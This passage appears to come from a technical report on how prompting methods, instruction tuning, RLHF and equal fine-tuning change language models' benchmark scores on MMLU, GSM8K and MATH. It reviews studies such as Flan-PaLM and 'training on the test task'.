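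1. Collect each model's scores on standard benchmarks and find the few weighted combinations that explain most of the differences between models. Ruan and colleagues used three: the general factor described earlier, one that emphasizes mathematics and coding, and one that mainly reflects programming. Together they explain about 97% of the variation and give each model a list of three numbers, S.
2. Within each family f, fit a straight line between these numbers and the logarithm of training compute C:

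   S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

3. Fit the error rate E on the exam of interest with an S-curve that all families share:

   E ≈ h σ(β·S + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here β contains one weight for each capability measure, α sets the curve's position, and h is its upper limit, which was 1 in most fits. The fourth step repeats the third with scores that the same models achieved using the technique, then compares the two curves.

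Substituting the second step into the third gives the error rate as a function of compute within one family:

E ≈ h σ((β·θ_f) log C + β·ν_f + α)

A technique that changed only α would shift every family's curve sideways. A change in β can alter the curves' slopes by different amounts, because θ_f depends on the family.

To draw all the models on one graph, Ruan and colleagues converted each model's capability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it:

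log C̄ = (β·S + α − b) / w

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the line that relates β·S + α to log compute for the Llama 2 models. A model that gets more capability from its training compute than Llama 2 does therefore appears further to the right than its own compute would place it.

They tested the method on GSM8K, which they left out of the benchmarks used to calculate S. They fitted the curves to 47 base models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Each model answered directly, with eight chain-of-thought examples, and with majority voting over five sampled solutions. The curves predicted the larger models' scores accurately in all three conditions. Predictions from training compute or parameter count alone were less reliable.

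The gain from chain of thought rose much more steeply with capability than the further gain from voting. The pooled results across model families therefore support the change of slope in the PaLM results. MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test, also had much larger weights in β when the models used chain of thought, so two models that score alike when answering directly can gain different amounts from it.

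Pretraining data affects where the gains begin. Microsoft's Phi models, trained on synthetic text, and the DeepSeek-Coder models, trained on code, began to benefit at lower compute than the other families, but their gains then grew more slowly. The threshold near 100 billion parameters therefore seems to reflect how developers trained models in 2022. The forecasting method makes no allowance for exam questions that leaked into the training data, and it requires either the future model's benchmark results or a reliable compute trend for its family.

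### Which exam subjects benefit

Most of the early evidence came from mathematics. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, making 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all the other categories combined, chain of thought averaged 56.8% and direct answering 56.1%. Even that small gain overstates the technique's advantage, because written reasoning uses more computation. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining answers to several prompts.

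They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Scores rose by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but improved little or not at all on most tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Wei and colleagues had already seen signs of this on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where the largest PaLM gained 1.8 points and GPT-3 lost 6.

MMLU includes both questions that involve calculation and questions that don't. Sprague and colleagues sorted them by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, a rough marker of calculation. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought. On the others, chain of thought made almost no difference to the score. The average gain on a mixed exam therefore depends heavily on how many of its questions involve calculation. If a fifth of them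 do, and chain of thought adds 20 points on those and nothing elsewhere, the overall score rises by 4 points. This helps explain why Davidson and colleagues estimated a much smaller compute-equivalent gain on MMLU than on GSM8K.

Chain of thought also helped on some tasks outside mathematics. Sprague and colleagues checked every pairing of the 14 models with 13 datasets on knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, using a strict significance threshold because they made so many comparisons. Chain of thought helped significantly in 59 of the 182 cases. Of those, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor MMLU-Pro, where mathematics accounted for most of the gain. Another ten were on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts, and six were on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries with a logical structure.

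To find out why chain of thought helps with mathematics, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. A model turned a GSM8K problem into a short Python program, then either answered directly from the program or worked through it step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, having the plan accounted for little of the gain, and working through it step by step accounted for much more. Using the interpreter worked even better in most cases. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mainly helps models carry out calculations and keep track of the results.

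LaMDA's trouble with equations seems to suggest the opposite, since it often failed to set up the problem. The 2024 models were better at writing a correct plan, so calculation was the harder part for them. The two experiments also separated planning from calculation at different points, because a Python program with named intermediate values is closer to a chain of thought than a single equation is.

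*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, still cites the finding that chain of thought often barely improves accuracy on MMLU. It also describes tasks where written reasoning lowers accuracy by overcomplicating problems the model could have solved directly.

### Models that already write out their reasoning

By 2024, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default when given a reasoning problem, because their developers had trained them to. Sprague and colleagues had to tell models to answer immediately to get direct answers for comparison. An ordinary score from a recent model therefore often already includes the gain that researchers measured with PaLM, so multiplying the model's training compute by PaLM's factor would count that gain twice.

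Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether including worked solutions in the prompt still helps such models. They used GSM8K and MATH to test instruction-tuned models from several families, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The experiment therefore measures how much the worked solutions add to that instruction, not the effect of the instruction itself.

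On GSM8K, prompts without examples scored highest when Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring program to read the answer in the box. Common scoring programs instead take the last number in a response, and a model without examples often wrote its answer in the box and then continued with other text. Examples had appeared to help under those programs mostly because they showed the models where to put the answer.

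With the corrected scoring, the researchers tried several ways of choosing examples, and most did no better than using no examples. The few improvements on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three questions. Solutions written by stronger models worked better than the traditional examples but rarely beat the instruction alone. The largest Qwen2.5 model did about as well when the researchers replaced half the words in its examples with "XXX", which suggests that it made little use of the examples.

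Examples still helped weaker and older models, including Llama 2 7B and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did best without them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models learn these patterns of reasoning during pretraining and instruction tuning, so the value of examples depends on training as well as size.

Results for reasoning models are less consistent. In *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025), chain-of-thought examples did not improve the score of R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on 500 MATH problems, however many examples the prompt contained. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that examples do improve reasoning models and reduce overthinking, though it acknowledges that researchers at DeepSeek, which makes the R1 models, had warned that examples might impair them. The 500-problem test could have missed a gain of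 a point or two.

Asking for explicit steps can also lower accuracy. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on conclusions that hold in general but allow exceptions, such as inferring that a particular bird can fly. Among models that scored above 75% without chain of thought, asking for it lowered accuracy by an average of 11%, although two versions of GPT-4o improved. Part of that average drop may come from how the group was selected, because models picked for a high score on one test tend to do somewhat worse on the next, whatever the prompt.

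## Instruction tuning: Flan-PaLM on MMLU

A base model has to be shown how to answer in the prompt each time it is used. Instruction tuning instead teaches the model how to answer by training it further on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction and paired with a correct response. In 2022 Google tuned the 540-billion-parameter PaLM this way and called the result Flan-PaLM, which scored 75.2% on MMLU, up from PaLM's 69.3%.

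### The procedure

Google's first version, called FLAN, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on 62 tasks. Flan-PaLM's training used about 1,800. Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, and Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Collect existing datasets that already contain correct answers, such as labelled movie reviews, translated sentences and reading-comprehension questions. Writing so many tasks from scratch would cost far too much.
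2. Write templates that turn the entries of each dataset into instructions, such as "Translate this sentence to Danish", followed by the sentence.
3. Mix the types of prompt. Some contain only the instruction, some add solved examples, and some ask for written reasoning.
4. Decide how much each source contributes, then train the base model briefly on the mixture.
5. Test the model on tasks left out of the training.

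An invented arithmetic problem illustrates the formats. The last row inverts the task, which is an easy way to get more tasks from the same data.

| Format | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Answer this question. A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs do 4 boxes hold? | 24 |
| With a solved example | Answer these questions. A car has 4 wheels. How many wheels do 3 cars have? 12. A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs do 4 boxes hold? | 24 |
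| With reasoning | Answer this question step by step. A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs do 4 boxes hold? | Each box holds 6 eggs, so 4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. The answer is 24. |
| Inverted | Write a question with the answer 24. | A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs do 4 boxes hold? |

*Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that instruction-tuning PaLM took 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain it. Pretraining used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the tuning used about 5 × 10²¹, roughly a sixtieth of GPT-3's training compute. The developer tunes the model only once, whereas a long prompt adds compute to every query.

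The last step, testing on left-out tasks, depends on how much those tasks differ from the training tasks. Practice on one question-answering dataset might help with another, so Bosma and Wei grouped their datasets by type and left out the whole group that a test dataset belonged to. The separation was less strict for MMLU in Flan 2022, the larger collection used for Flan-PaLM. That collection contained no MMLU questions but did contain ARC and a set of middle-school science exams, which are also multiple-choice. Part of any gain on MMLU may therefore come from practice at that kind of exam. Fine-tuning every model on the same exam-style data before comparing them would reduce this advantage.

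### Flan-PaLM's score and the way it answered

Google also made a version of PaLM with a short second stage of pretraining, called UL2R, and named it U-PaLM. Flan-U-PaLM had both treatments.

| Model | Added training compute | Method of answering | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | none | five examples | 69.3% |
| U-PaLM | 0.16% | five examples | 70.7% |
| Flan-PaLM | 0.2% | chain of thought and majority voting | 75.2% |
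| Flan-U-PaLM | about 0.4% | chain of thought and majority voting | 75.4% |

Flan-PaLM's 75.2% on MMLU, like Flan-U-PaLM's 75.4%, relied on chain of thought and voting, though this is easy to miss. Wei and Tay mention the method next to the 75.4%, but the original paper's conclusion, quoted in The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, calls the 75.2% a five-shot score. OpenAI also listed the 75.2% as five-shot when it later compared it with GPT-4's result.

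The 5.9-point gap between PaLM and Flan-PaLM therefore combines the effect of tuning with that of an answering method that uses more compute. Flan-PaLM may also gain more from chain of thought than PaLM would, because Flan's training data included written reasoning. Isolating the effect of tuning requires comparing the two models under the same method, with both answering directly or both reasoning and voting.

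The exam score also misses much of what instruction tuning is meant to improve. A base model sometimes repeats the question or ignores the instruction. Human testers preferred Flan-PaLM's responses to PaLM's nearly 80% of the time.

### Number of tasks and model size

The Decoder reports a large improvement from tuning on 282 tasks, but only a small difference between 282 and 1,836. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5, a family of smaller Google models, on random subsets ranging from 8 tasks to the full collection. MMLU scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tasks. That fits the first result, because going from 8 tasks to 282 takes about five doublings, and from 282 to 1,836 fewer than three.

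The choice of tasks matters more than the number of tasks. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several public collections and tested it on MMLU with examples in the prompt. It scored 31.1% after tuning on Super-Natural Instructions, which has about 1,600 tasks, and 52.4% after tuning on Flan 2022, which has only slightly more. The 21-point difference came from the tuning data alone, since both models had identical pretraining.

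The tuned version, Flan-T5, also beat OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 58 times as many parameters and a best score of 49.1%. The two started from different base models, so the result can't be attributed to tuning alone.

In Bosma and Wei's 2021 experiments, instruction tuning made large models better at unseen tasks but small ones worse. They suggested that small models might not have enough parameters to learn so many tasks. In 2022, Google used 30 times as many tasks and reported improvements in every model it tuned, from 80 million parameters to 540 billion. A shortage of parameters therefore can't fully explain why the small models got worse in 2021.

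Model size still limited how many tasks a model could benefit from. On tasks included in training, T5's scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though larger versions peaked later and declined less. On MMLU, every version except the smallest scored highest when trained on the full collection.

### Parts of the recipe

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, Longpre and colleagues removed them one at a time and tuned the 3-billion-parameter model again after each removal. They tested it on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters. Neither benchmark was in the training data. The BBH scores below come from prompts that asked for chain of thought.

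| Training mixture | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BBH with reasoning, zero-shot | BBH with reasoning, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 50.3% | 52.4% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| No chain-of-thought data | 47.5% | 46.9% | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3% | 38.7% | 18.6% | 23.3% |
| No inverted tasks | 41.7% | 41.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
| No balancing of sources | 45.4% | 45.8% | 13.8% | 15.4% |

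Leaving out the chain-of-thought data cut the few-shot BBH score by two-thirds, probably because most of the remaining training responses are short answers, which teach the model to answer at once even when the prompt asks for reasoning. But removing any other part of the training data also hurt BBH badly, so this result alone does not show that the reasoning data is especially important.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Longpre and colleagues took an equal mixture of six data sources, left out one at a time, and measured average accuracy on five question sets that called for step-by-step answers, including GSM8K. Leaving out the chain-of-thought source lowered accuracy from 41.4% to 29.1%, while leaving out any other source changed it by less than 3 points. The MMLU score fell by only half a point without the chain-of-thought data, which makes sense because many MMLU questions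 need no calculation.

Google got this benefit with only nine reasoning datasets. The Decoder reports that the tuned model would then reason step by step when asked, without a worked example in the prompt.

Putting a few solved examples into as little as 5% of the training prompts improved a small model's answers both to prompts with examples and to prompts without them. Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off between the two. A model tuned only on prompts without examples scored 47.3% on MMLU when it was given no examples and 38.7% when it was given some. Examples usually help a base model, so tuning without them can make them lower a model's score.

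Removing inverted tasks from training made almost no difference on tasks the model had trained on, but it lowered MMLU scores by 9 to 11 points. A developer who tested only on the trained tasks would therefore have dropped one of the most useful parts of the recipe.

### UL2R, a short second pretraining stage

UL2R continues training PaLM on the same data, without instructions, but with different prediction tasks. PaLM had learned by predicting each token from the tokens before it. In half of the UL2R tasks, the model is given the start of a passage and predicts the rest. In a quarter, it fills in short gaps of about three tokens each. In the last quarter, the gaps are long or up to half the text is missing. The model can also use context on both sides of each word in the text it is given, while PaLM used only what came before.

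Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, applied this to the largest PaLM for about 1.3 billion tokens, which took five days on 512 chips. They also applied it to copies of the model saved partway through pretraining. One copy matched the finished PaLM using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the finished model. The compute saving was between 2 and 2.35 times, depending on the comparison.

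The saving applies to average performance on 26 language tasks, which did not include MMLU. The researchers had only three checkpoints of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, compared with seven of the 8-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, the saving was largest in the middle of training and smaller at either end. For the larger model, it was still growing at the last measurement. A compute multiple for UL2R therefore depends on the model's size and how long it has trained.

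U-PaLM gained only 1.4 points on MMLU, which may be because much of MMLU tests knowledge. Tay and colleagues expected smaller gains in knowledge because the model saw no new data. Its results on other tasks fit this explanation. Its score rose from 55.3% to 67.0% on a test of whether a series of turns and steps leads back to the starting point, and from 54.9% to 58.5% on GSM8K with chain of thought, but fell from 91.2% to 87.5% on English proverbs.

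Google combined the methods by applying UL2R, then Flan. Flan-U-PaLM had the best average over four groups of tests, but on MMLU it led Flan-PaLM by just 0.2 points, or about 28 of the 14,079 questions.

### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

OpenAI found that post-training barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. The company used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's responses and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the law school admission test to sommelier theory, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

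RLHF raised the score on 13 of the 28 exams and lowered it on 15. AP Chemistry rose by 13.4 points and AP Microeconomics fell by 13.3, but these exams are short, so the changes amount to only eight questions in Chemistry and four in Microeconomics. If we treat the 28 exams as a sample of possible exams, the average difference of 0.3 points has a standard error of about 1.3. This comparison could therefore have missed a 2-point gain or loss from RLHF.

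OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. It left free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of collecting written answers probably favored a model that follows instructions. GPT-4's headline MMLU score of 86.4% also came from the base model, which had no instruction tuning. The base model answered with a single letter after five examples, yet it scored 11 points higher than Flan-PaLM did with chain of thought and voting.

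### Why tuning helped PaLM more than GPT-4

Some of the difference comes from the design of the comparisons. OpenAI's multiple-choice prompts contained solved questions with explanations, and GPT-4 wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. The prompt thus gave the base model much of what instruction tuning would have taught it. By contrast, PaLM's 69.3% and Flan-PaLM's 75.2% come from different methods of answering.

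The training also had different aims. *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, a later announcement of a Flan model, describes Flan as trained primarily on academic tasks, which resemble exam questions. Human raters reward responses that people like, which need not make a model better at chemistry. Longpre and colleagues note that tuning on human feedback has improved open-ended responses but worsened performance on many traditional benchmarks. InstructGPT's results were much the same.

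A third reason is that some base models have more to learn about taking exams. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, points out that small models often can't handle questions with lettered options. SmolLM2, for example, rose above chance on MMLU only after 6 trillion tokens of pretraining. Small models with less pretraining, including Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, improved markedly on MMLU during instruction tuning. Gamayun's developers were limited to 2.6 trillion tokens, so they added synthetic multiple-choice questions to the post-training data. For such models, tuning can replace some of the pretraining they would otherwise need to learn the format. GPT-4 could already handle the format, so tuning couldn't raise its score in this way.

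### Recent comparisons of base and tuned models

Newer models show mostly small gains. On the Polish-language benchmark *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), tuning raised the scores of eight out of nine base models. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.8 points for one version of Mistral 7B to a gain of 3.5 for Llama 3 8B, with an average gain of about 1.1. Llama 3 70B gained about half as much as Llama 3 8B. The larger Yi 1.5 model also gained less than the smaller one, with 0.3 points at 34 billion parameters and 0.5 at 9 billion.

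*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models of up to a trillion parameters with their tuned versions. On 500 questions from MATH, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%. Kimi K2, the largest model, scored 93.8% before tuning and 94.2% after. A different grading program reversed the order, giving 89.0% before and 88.6% after. On GSM8K with eight examples in the prompt, the large base models did slightly better than their tuned versions.

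In their most striking result, the tuned Kimi K2 scored near 68% on GSM8K without examples, about 31 points below its base model. The same model scored 94.2% on the much harder MATH questions, so a problem with the format or the grading seems more likely than a loss of mathematical ability. There may also be an error in the medical calculation results, since two different 3-billion-parameter base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

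The test conditions also favored the base models. Munjal and colleagues measured pass@20 rather than pass@1, which would miss most of the benefit of tuning if tuning mainly makes a model more likely to answer correctly on its first attempt. They made each base model begin its 20 answers with different first tokens, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling, which may have given less variety.

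## Equal fine-tuning for 56 base models

From late 2023, base models had often practised exam questions before any tuning, because developers had begun to mix instructions and solved questions into pretraining data. Comparisons between a base model and its tuned version rely on the base model having had no such practice. Two base models with the same pretraining compute could also have had very different amounts of practice before being tested on MMLU. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task" and measures how much of the apparent progress in base models it explains.

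A model can train on the test task without training on the test itself. If it has seen thousands of other multiple-choice questions, it has practiced the task even if it has never seen a question from MMLU, and no rule forbids this. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo openly included instruction data in pretraining, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta took a less direct approach, choosing the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by how well trial versions scored on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that scores pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps the top tenth of the text.

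### The gap at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, all with published token counts, and estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6ND. They split the models at November 2023, around the time technical reports began to mention these practices, and fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is exam accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. The max term is zero until log C reaches c, so the curve is flat up to that point and then rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute.

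The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant even when the researchers grouped models by family to account for similarities between models from the same developer. At face value, developers had learned to get much higher scores from the same compute. On the rising part of the curve, a constant lead of θ points equals a horizontal shift of θ/α in log compute.

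### The adjustment

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice exams. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples (200 million tokens). They trained each model on the data three times, which took little compute. For Llama 2 7B, pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the mathematics fine-tuning added 0.03% to the training compute.

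After equal fine-tuning, the gap between newer and older models fell to about half a point on each exam and was no longer significant. On MMLU, the newer models were slightly behind. Pretraining compute also explained more of the variation in scores, with R² rising from 0.943 to 0.989 on MMLU and from 0.901 to 0.958 on GSM8K. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and many that had scored at chance improved by more than 10 points.

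Differences between families shrank too. Before the adjustment, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, so making Pythia larger didn't seem to help, while Qwen 1.5 looked better than both Pythia and Llama 2. Afterward, the three families followed nearly the same line. Ruan and colleagues had found a separate line for each family, and on these two exams much of that separation seems to come from practice. The adjustment moved models an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one model by 16. It also shrank the apparent gains since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute, by a factor of about six on MMLU and five on GSM8K.

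The result did not depend much on the researchers' choice of cutoff date or learning rate. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 left an adjusted gap of at most 1.4 points. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, could have suited the older models better. The researchers gave each newer model whichever of five learning rates worked best on MMLU and left the older models unchanged, which changed the gap only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

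### Two checks on the explanation

If practice explains the newer models' lead, older models given practice should gain a similar lead over their original versions. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each older model with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOP of pretraining compute on the same material, this time in a single pass. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Some excess is expected because every copy received practice and some newer models may not have. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals then reduced the difference between them to about 0.6 points on each exam.

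The second check changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (a school science exam) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) normally use a cloze format. The prompt contains only the question, and the option the model rates as the most likely continuation counts as its answer. On MMLU, the model picks from lettered options instead.

| Exam | Gap, cloze format (points) | Gap, lettered options (points) | Gap, lettered options after equal practice (points) |
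|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models led older ones when the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, but this lead nearly disappeared when they fine-tuned every model on the MMLU material. Rewriting MMLU in cloze format cut its gap to 0.8 points. If newer models had memorized leaked questions, they should have had some advantage in both formats. Their lead on MMLU therefore seems to come mostly from being better at picking letters. Small models are especially biased toward option A.

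Models also seem to learn the multiple-choice format relatively late. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when different ways of asking for a fact started to work during pretraining. Completing a statement worked after 70,000 training steps, but multiple-choice questions worked only after 99,000.

### Chat models and harder exams

The same pattern appeared in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer ones led the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K before equal fine-tuning, and by about 0.1 and 2.7 after it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that developers of early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, unlike the developers of Flan, aimed for responses that people preferred. This may explain why the tuned models still needed the extra training.

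The researchers also tested the base models on five harder exams without preparing new practice material. They used models fine-tuned on the mathematics set for MATH and models fine-tuned on the multiple-choice set for the other exams.

| Exam | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | yes |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | no |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | no |
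| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | no |
| MATH, level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | yes |

The GPQA result is weak evidence because the best and worst models were only about 10 points apart, so any gap would have been small.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that gaps remained on MMLU-Pro and MATH because the practice questions did not match those exams well. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. With MMLU-Pro cut to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points before practice to an insignificant 1.6 after it, which supports their explanation. They did not run a similar test for MATH, so the newer models may have been slightly better at hard mathematics.

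### Sudden jumps above chance

Researchers call it emergence when scores stay near chance up to some level of compute and then start to climb, as they do on MMLU and GSM8K. Emergence makes forecasting difficult because chance-level scores don't show when the climb will begin. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested older models at several stages of fine-tuning and found that with more fine-tuning, the climb began at lower compute.

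| Exam | Practice examples | Compute at which scores start to rise (FLOP) | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

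On MMLU, practice moved the starting point down by a factor of about 23, roughly from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one. In cloze format, scores rise smoothly without practice, so much of the jump on MMLU seems to come from learning to answer with letters. MMLU still shows a jump with the Brier score, which takes into account the probability a model gives each option, although Schaeffer and colleagues had argued in 2023 that such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring.

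Practice can also help predict a jump before it happens. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used small models to estimate when larger ones would rise above chance:

1. Take copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved at different points in pretraining, when its scores are still close to chance.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of material for the exam.
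3. Fit a curve to how the starting point of the climb moves as the amount of material grows.
4. Extend that curve down to the few examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

Instead of compute, they used pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models of different sizes with the same loss had similar exam scores. With loss L and D fine-tuning examples, their formula for accuracy P is

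P = s · max(E(D) − L, 0) + b, where E(D) = k(log D)^a + m

E(D) is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, s is the slope beyond that point, and b is the score before it. The constants k, a and m describe how practice changes E(D).

They checked the predictions against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four exams, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of loss of the true one. To see how early they could make a prediction, they left out the later copies of the small model. On MMLU, they could still predict the jump from the remaining copies, although the first model past it had used 4.3 times as much compute. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K and about 2 on two other exams. One GSM8K prediction between two successful ones narrowly missed the target, so the method is not entirely stable even within this range.

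Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 would start solving problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion. The predicted point was only 0.15 nats below that model's loss, so the 0.1 nats of error they allowed can correspond to a large difference in model size.

### Whether fine-tuning could hide real progress

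Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has. The same uncertainty affects the comparison of the 56 base models after equal fine-tuning. Equal scores mean equal pretraining if fine-tuning only brings out what the models learned in pretraining, but if the models also learn the subject during fine-tuning, that could erase a real difference between them.

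Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for MMLU than for GSM8K. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples would teach older models arithmetic, so the GSM8K gap would close even if newer models had learned more arithmetic from better data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) points out that the practice material for MMLU is largely reading comprehension, so it can't have taught older models much law or medicine. The cloze format also nearly removed the MMLU gap without any fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have no comparable check for GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice.

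Their causal analysis separates the effect of a model's date into pretraining compute, practice at the task, and everything else, such as better data or design. They estimate that practice gave newer models 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. Their estimates for everything else are −0.4 and 0.0 points, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The data are therefore consistent with these other factors raising or lowering GSM8K scores by about 6 points.

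The researchers assume that practice after pretraining works much like practice during it, and that all the models received enough practice that more would make no difference. They support the second assumption by noting that older models caught up with newer ones, but that is also the result they are trying to explain.

The same fine-tuning does not always equalize models' scores. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025), three base models given the same fine-tuning on tables scored 26.7, 32.3 and 37.7 on questions about Wikipedia tables. The models may have differed in pretraining compute, so this does not contradict the MMLU result.

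Two of the three researchers later extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), fine-tuning every model on the same material for each benchmark. Model rankings became much more consistent across benchmarks, and a single number per model then reproduced nearly the whole table of scores. Zhang and colleagues still consider ordinary testing useful for judging a model that people will use without fine-tuning, because those users benefit from its practice during pretraining.

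### Models trained to reason

The newest models in the 2025 study date from mid-2024, before developers began training models heavily to reason. Wang and Heckel, at a different institution, applied equal fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models, and to versions that other groups had trained further to reason.

They first found that the results of equal fine-tuning for reasoning depended on which worked solutions they used. They tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 1,000 solutions from each of four collections, and its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points across the four. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only one set of mathematics practice material, so their GSM8K result might also depend on the set they chose.

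Wang and Heckel used reinforcement learning instead. They first trained each model on one question with a known answer, then on the exam questions themselves without the answer key, rewarding answers that matched the majority of 32 attempts. To check whether the models were just adapting to those questions, they trained several models on half of the MATH problems and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

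Before this preparation, the published scores of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning versions averaged 27 points above the base model's. Afterward, the average gap almost disappeared. In a similar test, a base version of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH, while a version with reasoning training fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains from reasoning training reflect familiarity with the task.

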